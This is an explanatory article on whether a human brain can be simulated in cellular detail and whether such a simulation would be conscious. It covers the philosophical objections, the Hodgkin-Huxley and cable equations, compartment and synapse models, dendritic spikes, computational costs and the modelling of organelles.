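# Simulating a brain in cellular detail: whether it can be done, and whether the result would be a mind

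## Two objections to a detailed brain simulation

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how activity in all or part of a brain changes from moment to moment. The most detailed kind, the biophysical simulation, calculates the voltages and currents in each cell from the physics of the cell's membrane, and some versions also include the chemistry inside the cell. Neuroscientists build these models to study how brain circuits work. Philosophers are interested in them because a computer that simulated a whole human brain this way might have a mind, with experiences of its own.

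Critics of detailed brain simulation raise two objections. One is that a brain has far too many working parts for a computer to track. The other is that even a perfect calculation would only describe a brain, just as a simulated nuclear explosion describes a blast without destroying anything.

### Neurons and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. Each has a membrane, a film of fatty molecules about five millionths of a millimetre thick, with salty fluid on both sides. The charged atoms in the fluid (mainly sodium, potassium, calcium and chloride) cannot get through the film unaided. They pass through ion channels, protein pores that open and shut, many of them in response to the voltage across the membrane. The inside of a resting neuron is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. If the voltage at some point rises far enough, sodium channels there open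 and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. A moment later potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, lasts about a millisecond at any one spot and travels along the cell.

A neuron's branching dendrites gather signals from other neurons, and its axon, a thin fibre, carries spikes away. Where the axon meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite, the two form a synapse. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the two cells. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* describes how an arriving spike triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters from small sacs on the sending side, and how these act on receptors and channels on the receiving side. The receiving cell's voltage then shifts slightly up or down. Synapses also change over time, which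 is part of how brains learn. Like all complex cells, neurons contain working parts called organelles. Mitochondria, for instance, supply energy, and the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of inner membranes, helps make proteins and stores calcium.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum at the back of the head and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. It estimates the number of synapses at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron.

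The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that it comes from four male brains, and that these data are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other such study Goriely could find, on five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure. The dispute matters little for planning a simulation, because the range spans less than a factor of two, while the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten.

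### Simulation and emulation

A simulation consists of stored numbers, a rule for updating them and a time step. Take a small patch of membrane whose voltage drifts back towards its resting level, quickly when the gap is large and slowly when it is small. Suppose the patch rests at −70 millivolts, now stands at −60, and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds (the time in which the gap shrinks to about a third). With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program computes

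new voltage = −60 − (0.1 ÷ 20) × 10 = −60.05 millivolts,

stores the result and starts over, ten thousand times for every simulated second. The voltage is a state variable, a quantity that the program must store and update at every step. The resting level and the time constant are parameters: they stay fixed during the run, and somebody has to measure or estimate them beforehand. A biophysical simulation of a brain repeats this kind of step for an enormous number of patches, with further state variables for the channels, the synapses and perhaps the organelles.

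None of this requires the programmer to understand how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for copying brains into software, proposed that a database of low-level facts and a set of local update rules would be enough. They also gave the general form of the procedure. A system has a state x(t), receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

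One system simulates another if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. The simulator's update rule, F, may be completely different from the original's rule, f. Emulation is stricter and requires F to be the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation's outputs agree with the original's because its internal states match at every step.

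Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on one person's diary will pick up the writer's style and opinions, and may imitate them convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so no amount of training on the text can determine what the brain contained.

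Every emulation copies a system at some level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor but not the currents in its circuits, and omitting the currents makes no difference to users. Nobody knows which details of a brain could be safely left out. Sandberg and Bostrom called the choice of "relevant properties" a crucial issue, and seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues still listed it as unresolved.

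In practice people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, and neuroscientists commonly say "simulation" for models that work through a cell's own mechanisms. Both objections concern a machine of this kind. It would emulate the whole brain at the level of ion channels, dendrites and organelles, which is very different from a program trained to talk like a particular person.

### The two arguments

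The feasibility objection runs as follows:

1. A faithful simulation of a brain must include every cellular detail.
2. That detail is too much for a computer to calculate.
3. Therefore nobody can simulate a brain faithfully.

People who say a simulation must include every detail usually point to some neglected process that affects the brain's signals. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a summary of the neuroscientist Anil Seth's views, gives an example: some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a human brain would have to simulate metabolism too. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess machines for consciousness, describes a more general argument by Milinkovic and Aru. They hold that processes from ion channels up to brain-wide rhythms are so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters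 the entire computation. But even if a process matters, a model may not have to include all of it, because one averaged number can sometimes replace the details of a million molecules.

The description objection has nothing to do with quantity:

1. Simulating a physical property does not produce that property.
2. Consciousness is a physical property of brains.
3. Therefore simulating a brain does not produce consciousness.

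"Consciousness" here means experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. The argument is valid as long as its opening premise covers every physical property. If the premise covers only some, such as heat and blast, a defender of the argument still has to show that consciousness belongs with them. Kanai and Ma (2026) likewise argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must name the structure that consciousness needs and the simulation lacks.

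Either objection can succeed while the other fails. A computer of unlimited size and speed could follow every molecule in a brain, which would answer the feasibility objection but not the description objection. A proof that the right computation is enough for experience would answer the description objection, but a simulated mind would still be impossible if that computation needed more steps than any machine could perform.

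According to Chandaria and colleagues, the case for minds in silicon rests on three claims, each of which a critic can contest separately. These are that the relevant workings of the brain are computable in principle, that the computation is manageable on hardware that can physically exist, and that it preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on. The feasibility objection is that the computation is not manageable or, in its strongest form, that the brain is not computable at all. The description objection concerns only whether the computation preserves what matters for a mind.

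The research literature divides the same way. The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom and the report by Zanichelli and colleagues are about whether anyone could build an emulation, and leave consciousness aside. Kanai and Ma write about consciousness and do not claim that present digital systems have the organisation it requires.

The two arguments are easy to confuse because they share examples, such as metabolism. A critic can cite metabolism as one more process for the programmer to include, which makes the simulation more demanding. A critic can also cite it as something that a living cell does and a computer does not. Adding metabolism to the program doesn't answer this second argument, because the program would only calculate it.

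### What "infeasible" can mean

A simulation may be infeasible only because today's machines cannot run it. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors, ahead of calculating power, as the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size. Engineers can raise these limits. Slowness alone does not count as failure either, since Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, even if the machine takes a day to compute one second of brain activity.

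A much stronger claim is that no practicable machine could ever do the calculation, because it would take too much matter, energy or time. The standard example comes from quantum physics. To describe a general joint quantum state of 300 two-state particles, an ordinary computer must store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large joint states of this kind, ordinary computers could not simulate it in practice, but the mainstream view is that it does not. Chandaria and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that such states in the brain last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural signals take a thousandth of a second or longer. Some researchers dispute the calculation.

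Simulating a brain would be impossible in principle if no step-by-step procedure could simulate one correctly, even with unlimited memory and time. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued for something like this, on the ground that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can calculate.

Another objection in principle is chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two nearly identical runs diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave this way. No simulation will therefore predict every spike in a particular brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains work despite being noisy, so a copy whose errors stay below the noise would behave in a way the original might have.

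The usual objection to feasibility is that a brain has too many variables to simulate. A finite number of variables, however large, does not make simulation impossible in principle. At most, it means that today's machines, or any we could practically build, are too small.

### Functionalism and biological naturalism

Most disagreement over the description objection comes from different views about what minds depend on. According to functionalism, a mental state is the state it is because of its causes, its effects, and how it interacts with the system's other states. On this view, what the system is made of does not matter in itself, much as a titanium pump that does the work of a heart is a heart.

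Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties that computation alone does not supply. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends a version in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

Functionalism alone does not imply that a simulated brain would have a mind. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a functionalist may think pain's function includes affecting hormones and triggering survival responses, which is more than processing data. The conclusion that the simulation would have a mind requires computational functionalism, the narrower view that performing the right computation is enough. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) summarizes this view with the familiar comparison of the mind to software and the brain to the hardware it runs on.

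Biological naturalism does not rule out every artificial mind either. If consciousness comes from certain causal powers of living tissue, some other material might in principle have those powers. A biological naturalist can even accept that a computer could calculate everything a brain does, and deny only that the calculation would produce any experience.

### Whether a simulated brain could be harmed

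Zanichelli and colleagues mention rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments as one use for brain emulation. To test a painkiller or an antidepressant on a simulated brain, researchers would first have to put it into the state that corresponds to pain or depression. This would hurt nobody if the description objection is correct. But if the objection is wrong and the machine can be built, they might be hurting someone thousands of times over, because they could copy the program and run the copies at high speed.

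Suffering requires more than experience. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose argument Chandaria and colleagues summarise, sets four conditions. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself that leads it to take a bad state as its own, be capable of bad states, and be unable to detach itself from those states by recognising them as mere representations. Metzinger adds that designers would remove the risk of suffering if they could reliably avoid any one of the four. That advice suits a machine designed from scratch better than it suits a copied brain, because a human brain meets all four conditions. A copy faithful enough to be useful for research on pain would keep whatever the self-model and the bad states depend on, provided that computation can support them at all.

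Chandaria and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which people credit a machine with experiences it lacks and may divert resources to it from humans and animals. People might also forgo experiments on simulated brains that would have spared real patients and laboratory animals. They could face that choice well before anyone can simulate a human brain, because mice can suffer too, and a mouse brain has only about 70 million neurons.

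## How ion channels and dendrites are turned into equations

The patch of membrane in the earlier worked example could only return to its resting voltage. Real membrane can also fire a spike, because its ion channels open and shut as the voltage changes. To model a whole neuron, a programmer adds channels to the patch and joins many such patches in the shape of the cell.

### The membrane as a circuit

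A capacitor is two conductors separated by an insulator. It stores charge, and the voltage across it is proportional to the charge. A cell membrane is a capacitor because its fatty film insulates two salty fluids, which conduct electricity, from each other. Together, the ion channels of one kind act like a resistor whose resistance changes as they open and shut. They also act as if they were connected to a small battery, because each kind of ion is more concentrated on one side of the membrane and tends to flow towards the other.

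Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, turned this circuit into an equation that detailed neuron models still use. In modern notation it reads

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

The left side is the current that charges the membrane. C is the capacitance, about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, V is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, and dV/dt is the rate at which V changes. On the right, I is any current from elsewhere, such as an experimenter's electrode. The other three terms are the current through the sodium channels, the current through the potassium channels, and a small permanent leak of chloride and other ions.

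Each of these currents is a conductance (the inverse of a resistance) multiplied by a driving force. The constants g_Na, g_K and g_L are the largest conductances the membrane can reach, which are 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre in the squid nerve that Hodgkin and Huxley studied. The driving force is the difference between V and the equilibrium potential, the voltage at which that kind of ion would stop flowing. The equilibrium potential is about +50 millivolts for sodium (E_Na), −77 for potassium (E_K) and −54 for the leak (E_L).

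The gating variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium can cross at a site only when four similar particles in the membrane are all in the right position. If each is in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴. Sodium needs three particles in position, each with probability m, and a blocking particle out of the way, which has probability h.

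The squid membrane rests at −65 millivolts, where m is about 0.05, h is 0.60 and n is 0.32. With these values, the equation gives an inward sodium current of 1.2 microamperes per square centimetre, an inward leak current of 3.2 and an outward potassium current of 4.4. The three currents cancel, so V stays constant.

### How the squid axon yielded m, h and n

The squid's giant axon is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to take an electrode along its inside. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current is needed. While the voltage is constant, the capacitor draws no current, so the supplied current equals the current through the channels. They then replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which left mostly potassium current, and subtracted this recording from the one in normal seawater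 to get the sodium current.

The potassium conductance rose after a delay, in an S-shaped curve, when the voltage jumped up. When the voltage dropped back, the conductance fell at once, with no delay. A single quantity that approaches its target exponentially cannot do both, but its fourth power can. If n rises as 1 − e^(−t), then n⁴ barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. If n falls as e^(−t), then n⁴ falls as e^(−4t), which is still a plain exponential. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore let n follow the simplest possible rule,

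dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n,

where α_n is the rate at which particles move into position and β_n the rate at which they leave. Both rates depend only on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, n settles at α_n/(α_n + β_n) with a time constant of 1/(α_n + β_n). Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these two numbers to recordings at a dozen voltages, from 6 to 109 millivolts above rest, and drew smooth curves through the results.

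The fourth power makes the conductance very sensitive to voltage. In one axon, n was 0.32 at rest and settled at 0.95 when the clamp raised the voltage by 100 millivolts. Tripling n multiplied the potassium conductance by about 80.

The sodium conductance needed two variables because it rises and then falls again even while the voltage stays high. The variable m, which describes the opening of the sodium channels, follows the same kind of rule as n but changes much faster. The variable h, which describes how they shut off, falls slowly when the voltage rises.

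Hodgkin and Huxley chose these equations because they fitted the data. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the potassium delay better, but they did not think the improvement worth the complication. They also warned that their physical interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". The history *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers mentions ion channels, whose existence other researchers established later. The standard equation for the most detailed brain simulations was therefore a simplification from the start, with three numbers replacing the motions of a great many protein molecules.

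### One spike

In one case that Hodgkin and Huxley calculated, a brief shock raises the voltage of an axon at 6 °C from −65 to −50 millivolts. If the voltage stayed at −50, m in their equations would move from 0.05 towards 0.25 with a time constant of 0.4 milliseconds. h would move from 0.60 towards 0.15 and n from 0.32 towards 0.55, both with time constants above 4 milliseconds. The sodium channels therefore open about ten times faster than they shut off, and about ten times faster than the potassium channels open.

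Since the sodium current depends on m³, a fivefold rise in m multiplies the current by about a hundred. Before h has fallen much, the sodium current into the cell is about 110 microamperes per square centimetre, while the potassium and leak currents out of it total about 11. This raises V at around 100 millivolts per millisecond, which increases m further, and V rises rapidly towards +50 millivolts.

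The voltage, V, stops short of +50 millivolts because the slower variables, h and n, have had time to change. As h falls, the sodium channels shut, and as n rises, potassium flows out and pulls the voltage down. Because n is slow to recover, V dips below its resting level for several milliseconds. Early in this dip, even a strong shock produces no second spike, and somewhat later it produces a small one. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the response to a 90-millivolt shock at various moments after a spike, and the results agreed well with recordings from a real axon.

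This agreement is good evidence for the equations, because Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted them only to recordings at clamped voltages, where no spike can occur. The model's threshold was also nearly right. It fired once the voltage stayed about 6 millivolts above rest, while the axon fired at about 8. But the calculated spikes peaked too sharply, and the model exchanged too little sodium and too much potassium across the membrane during each spike.

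Other neurons have many more kinds of channel than the squid axon. For each extra kind, modellers add a current to the right side of the equation, usually with one or two gating variables of its own. The method stays the same, but each addition gives the computer more numbers to update.

### From a patch to a branching cell

So far the equation describes membrane at a single voltage. In a real neuron the voltage varies from place to place, and current flows along the inside of the cell from higher voltage to lower. Dayan and Abbott's textbook chapter *Model Neurons II* treats this as a separate kind of complexity from the interplay of the channels. It matters most in the dendrites. According to *Linear Cable Theory*, another textbook chapter, dendrites can make up to 98 per cent of a neuron's surface, and almost none of the excitatory synapses (those that push a cell towards firing) are on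 the cell body.

Consider a thin, leaky tube of membrane with no voltage-sensitive channels. At each point, the current arriving along the inside must either charge the membrane, leak out through it or continue along the tube. If V is the voltage above rest and x the distance along the tube, this gives the cable equation:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V.

The term on the left is the net current arriving from either side, which depends on how sharply the voltage profile bends. The terms on the right are the current that charges the membrane and the current that leaks out. The time constant τ is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. The length constant λ is the square root of the membrane's resistance divided by the resistance along the inside. A steady voltage fades with distance as e^(−x/λ), falling by 63 per cent over each length constant.

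Signals can lose most of their strength along the dendrites of human cortical neurons. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports a length constant of 195 micrometres for steady signals travelling towards the cell body. At that rate, a steady signal starting 800 micrometres away would arrive at less than 2 per cent of its original size, and brief signals fade even faster.

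To describe a spike travelling along an axon, Hodgkin and Huxley put their channel currents into the cable equation in place of the simple leak. They could not practicably solve the resulting equation by hand, so they assumed that the spike keeps its shape as it moves, guessed its speed and calculated the voltage step by step. If the guess was wrong, the voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried another. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon.

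That shortcut doesn't work for a branching dendrite with inputs scattered all over it. Programmers instead cut the cell into compartments, short pieces that each have one voltage. Compartment number i follows the equation for a patch, with two extra terms for its neighbours:

C_i dV_i/dt = G(V_{i−1} − V_i) + G′(V_{i+1} − V_i) − (channel and synapse currents).

G and G′ are the conductances along the inside of the dendrite, and they are larger for short, thick pieces. A compartment at a fork has three neighbours.

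Dayan and Abbott require each compartment to be small relative to the length constant, λ, so that the voltage barely varies across it. A common rule of thumb is a tenth of λ, or about 20 micrometres using the figure from Gidon and colleagues. Branched dendrites need smaller compartments. The two arms of a fork can have different voltages, so every stretch between forks needs at least one compartment of its own. Branches also get thinner towards their tips, and λ shrinks with the square root of the thickness, so a branch a quarter as thick needs compartments half as long.

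As an exception, a fork behaves electrically like one continuous cylinder if the parent branch's thickness, raised to the power 3/2, equals the sum of the daughters' thicknesses, each raised to the same power. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2017) attribute this to a model by Rall. If a dendrite 2 micrometres thick splits into two equal branches, for example, each must be about 1.26 micrometres thick. The branches must also receive matching inputs. If they do not, each piece needs its own equation.

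### Adding synapses

The synapse model that takes the least computation adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to the receiving cell's voltage each time a spike arrives. The weight is a parameter, so the synapse needs no state variable.

A more realistic synapse opens a conductance that rises and fades. The current is g(t)(V − E), where E is close to 0 millivolts for excitatory synapses, and a common formula for the conductance is

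g(t) = g_max N(e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁)).

Here τ₁ sets the rise and τ₂ the decay, and N scales the curve so that its peak equals g_max. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) gives typical values for the two main receptors for the neurotransmitter glutamate. The AMPA receptor has a rise constant of 0.3 milliseconds, a decay constant of 1.8 milliseconds and a peak conductance of 0.7 nanosiemens. The NMDA receptor is slower, with rise and decay constants of 8 and 35 milliseconds, and peaks at 1.3 nanosiemens. With the dendrite at −75 millivolts, one AMPA synapse lets in about 53 picoamperes at its peak. If other synapses have already raised the dendrite to −40 millivolts, the same synapse lets in only 28. The combined effect of neighbouring AMPA inputs is therefore smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which a fixed weight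 cannot reproduce.

Each of the two exponentials is a state variable that shrinks by a constant factor at every time step and jumps when a spike arrives. A synapse with both receptors has four of these state variables.

Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after repeated spikes, an effect called short-term plasticity. A common model tracks the fraction of neurotransmitter still available. If each spike releases half of what is available, a second spike soon afterwards has only a little over half the effect of the first. The supply then recovers over the next few hundred milliseconds. A second variable can track the fraction each spike releases, since at some synapses this rises with use. If the model also includes learning, the synapse's weight becomes a state variable too, because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, it changes with the history of spikes.

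### Spikes inside dendrites

Dendrites contain their own voltage-sensitive channels, and a group of inputs can set off a local spike that is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The spike may or may not reach the cell body. *Local processors*, a review of active dendrites, describes how neuroscientists moved away from their traditional view of dendrites as passive cables that collect inputs and add them up.

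Some of these spikes depend on sodium channels and work much as they do in the axon. Others depend on calcium channels and usually last longer. A third kind depends on NMDA receptors, which magnesium ions block when the dendrite is near rest. In the formula that Li and colleagues use, the fraction of the NMDA conductance available at voltage V is

1/(1 + e^(−0.077V)/3.57).

About 1 per cent of NMDA receptors are unblocked at −75 millivolts, 14 per cent at −40 and 43 per cent at −20. A few inputs close together can raise the voltage enough to unblock more receptors, and the current through those raises it further, which can produce an NMDA spike. *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* reports that human neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex can produce these spikes, but less readily than rodent neurons, mainly because human dendrites are wider.

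Local spikes let a neuron detect coincidences. When a neuron fires, a spike also travels from the cell body back into the dendrites. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which this returning spike makes it easier for input at the far end of the main dendrite to trigger a calcium spike, which then makes the cell fire a rapid burst. The burst signals that input reached both ends of the cell at about the same time.

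It is less clear how often this happens in a working brain. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* reports simulations of neurons in rat cortex receiving input from a whisker. The input failed to produce a calcium spike in the dendrite in 97 per cent of about 8.6 million trials, and the simulated dendritic voltages closely matched recordings from anaesthetised rats. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) studied awake mice running through a virtual maze. They found that dendrites in the hippocampus were mostly active together with the cell body, though less closely the further they were from it, and saw two distinct kinds of calcium event. Dendritic spikes therefore occur in living animals, but a model tuned to cells in a dish could easily exaggerate their role.

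### Graded spikes in human dendrites

Nearly all of this knowledge came from rodents until researchers could record from human tissue. Gidon and colleagues used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode on the cell body of a neuron in layer 2 or 3 and another on its main dendrite, often 300 micrometres or more away. They then injected current into the dendrite and recorded the voltage at both electrodes.

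Gidon and colleagues found that strong enough current produced spikes that began in the dendrite. The spikes averaged 44 millivolts in height and about 4 milliseconds in width. A drug that blocks sodium channels did not stop them in any of the four cells tested, but blocking calcium channels stopped them in all five cells tested. The spikes also appeared in four cells from tumour patients, so epilepsy is an unlikely cause.

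Unlike ordinary spikes, these calcium spikes became smaller as the input grew stronger. They were largest when the current just reached threshold and shrank roughly exponentially as it increased, with a decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. On the fitted curve, a current of twice the threshold produces a spike about 8 per cent as high as one at threshold. The dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20.

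Gidon and colleagues proposed that such a dendrite can compute exclusive-or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A neuron that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold cannot do this. Suppose input X contributes a, input Y contributes b, and the neuron fires when the total exceeds θ. It must be silent with no input, so θ is at least zero. It must fire for X alone and for Y alone, so a and b are each greater than θ. But then a + b is also greater than θ, and the neuron wrongly fires when both are active. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts that researchers therefore long assumed exclusive-or needed a network with several layers. A dendrite whose spikes shrink under strong input can compute it alone, because it responds strongly to either input but weakly to both together.

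Gidon and colleagues recorded the graded spikes directly, but they demonstrated exclusive-or in a compartment model, with 25 synapses for each input. Either input alone triggered a large dendritic spike, and the two together triggered only a small one. The model produced these spikes with an artificial current shaped to match the recordings, rather than with individual calcium channels.

Li and colleagues later tested how well the effect persists with more natural input. They used the same artificial current in models of three human neurons, and compared synapses that fired at random times with synapses that all fired at once. With random timing, the models still computed exclusive-or, whether the synapses were close together or spread over many branches, and the suppression reached the cell body. The effect disappeared when the synapses all fired at once. Nobody has yet shown that a living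 human brain uses this operation.

If a single dendrite can respond less to more input, a simulated point neuron that adds up its inputs will sometimes fire when the real cell would not. Replacing each neuron with a few simple units might solve this, but how many would be needed is still an open question.

### Stepping through time

A program for detailed neuron models, such as the widely used NEURON, repeats one cycle. It calculates each gate's opening and closing rates from the present voltage in its compartment and updates the gate's state. It then adds up the conductances of the open channels and active synapses and uses them to calculate the new voltages. If the cell has fired, the program schedules the spike to arrive at other cells after a suitable delay.

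Hodgkin and Huxley went through much the same cycle by hand, with steps from 0.01 milliseconds at the start of a spike to 1 millisecond during the slow changes after it. They stopped some runs while the voltage was still falling from its peak because of the labour involved. NEURON's default step is 0.025 milliseconds, or 40,000 steps for each simulated second.

The simple rule in the earlier example calculates each new voltage from the old voltages alone. Neighbouring compartments a micrometre long exchange charge so quickly that this rule overshoots unless the time steps are extremely short. With the membrane properties that Li and colleagues use, and a dendrite 1 micrometre thick, the longest safe step is about 9 nanoseconds, nearly three thousand times shorter than NEURON's default. Simulators avoid the need for such short steps by solving for all the new voltages in a cell together, so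 that each is consistent with its neighbours' new values. Because a dendritic tree has no loops, the amount of computation stays proportional to the number of compartments.

### What one neuron costs

Suppose a modeller gives every synapse on a neuron its own compartment, with its own voltage and chemistry. A neuron with 10,000 synapses then has 10,000 compartments, each about a micrometre long. This count is deliberately generous, since compartments of 20 micrometres seemed short enough to model the voltage alone.

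Each compartment might have 20 state variables: one for its voltage, one for its calcium level, 12 for the gates of six or more kinds of channel, four for the AMPA and NMDA conductances and two for short-term plasticity. The whole neuron therefore has

10,000 × 20 = 200,000 state variables.

A point neuron has one or two variables. The simplest kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, stores only a voltage, which drifts towards its resting value, changes with the input and resets when it reaches a threshold. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) recommends a model with a second variable that stands in for the slower channels. This model can imitate 20 firing behaviours of real neurons, such as bursts and delayed spikes, though not all at the same time.

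Izhikevich also estimated how many arithmetic operations each model needs for one millisecond of simulated time.

| Model | State variables | Time step | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 5 |
| Izhikevich's own model | 2 | 1 ms | 13 |
| Morris–Lecar | 2 | 0.1 ms | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 4 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 |

The Morris–Lecar model, built for barnacle muscle, has no more variables than Izhikevich's but takes 46 times as much computation. Simulating it means tracing the shape of every spike in short steps, and each step involves exponentials and similar functions, which are slow to compute. The Hodgkin–Huxley figure likewise comes from ten steps of 120 operations each, assuming that one exponential takes ten operations.

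These figures overstate how much computation the simple models save. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long compared the models using time steps short enough to make each one accurate. They found that the integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least computation, but that Izhikevich's model needed about as much as Hodgkin and Huxley's.

Dividing a neuron into compartments adds far more computation than modeling its channels does. At Izhikevich's rate, a neuron with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments needs 12 million operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 5 for an integrate-and-fire neuron. Replacing the integrate-and-fire neuron with one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment multiplies the computation by 240, and using 10,000 compartments to represent the cell's shape multiplies it by another 10,000. The neuron described here would need more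 than 12 million operations, because each of its compartments has 20 variables instead of the four in Hodgkin and Huxley's model.

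## What simulating organelles and molecules adds

The example neuron in the previous section had 20 state variables in each compartment, nearly all for voltages, gates and synapses. It represented calcium with a single number and left out organelles.

Organelles affect signalling mainly by changing quantities that an electrical model holds fixed. The number of receptors at a synapse, for example, sets its peak conductance, g_max. The cell adds and removes receptors continually, so g_max is constant only over short periods. A model with fixed parameters could therefore simulate a second of brain activity accurately but be badly wrong over a day. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation would have to include individual molecules and their changing shapes.

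### What organelles do for a neuron's signals

Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs joined to the dendrite by a narrow neck. Calcium entering a spine triggers the changes in synaptic strength that underlie learning. Some of this calcium can come from the endoplasmic reticulum, which stores it. Channels in its membrane called ryanodine receptors open when the calcium around them rises, so a little calcium from a synapse can release much more from the store. *Calcium dynamics in small spaces* (McCabe, Hernández Mesa and Rangamani, 2025) reports that about 48 per cent of adult spines contain endoplasmic reticulum. In 10 to 20 per cent, it forms a stack of discs called the spine apparatus, which experiments have linked to spatial learning.

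*Calcium modeling of spine apparatus-containing human dendritic spines* describes models of nine spines reconstructed from human cortex removed during surgery. The models behaved like switches, in that a calcium signal in the head of a spine either reached the dendrite or failed to. An electrical model without a calcium store would not reproduce this behavior.

On the sending side of the synapse, the axon swells into a bouton, which holds neurotransmitter in sacs called vesicles. *Comparative synaptosome imaging* gives an average of 250 vesicles in cultured hippocampal synapses, with a range from 36 to 544. After a vesicle releases its contents, the cell pulls the membrane back in, forms a new vesicle, refills it and returns it to the release site. *Power-law adaptation in the presynaptic vesicle cycle* models this as a loop of five pools. For most steps, the rate at which vesicles move from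 pool i to pool j is

r = (c/τ) × (P_i/P_i,max) × (1 − P_j/P_j,max),

where P is the number of vesicles in a pool, P_max is the most it can hold, τ is the time the step takes and c is a scaling constant. Vesicles move fastest when the first pool is full and the next is empty. Each spike then releases a vesicle that is ready with a probability of 0.2. The simpler model of short-term plasticity in the previous section squeezes this whole loop into one or two numbers.

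Recycling vesicles takes energy, much of which comes from ATP made by mitochondria, the molecule that powers most of a cell's pumps. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* reports that every bouton examined in rat cortex contained at least one mitochondrion, and that mitochondria took up 15 per cent of a bouton's volume on average. A vesicle also needs a working proton pump to refill. *Quantitative Synaptic Biology* puts the average at only one or two pumps per vesicle, so losing a single pump molecule can leave a vesicle empty. Modellers can include the energy supply too. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* connects it to a simpler vesicle cycle with two pools.

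Synapses also need a steady supply of new proteins. Each synapse has about 300 copies of PSD-95, a protein that helps hold receptors in place. *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* estimates that a cultured neuron with 2,000 synapses makes 79 copies of it a minute, which replaces about a fifth of the total every day. Neurons make some of their proteins in the dendrites, near where they use them. This may help a synapse stay strong longer than its molecules last. *Coupled feedback loops maintain synaptic long-term potentiation* explores one way this could work, in which feedback loops connect production of the enzyme PKMζ with the movement of AMPA receptors.

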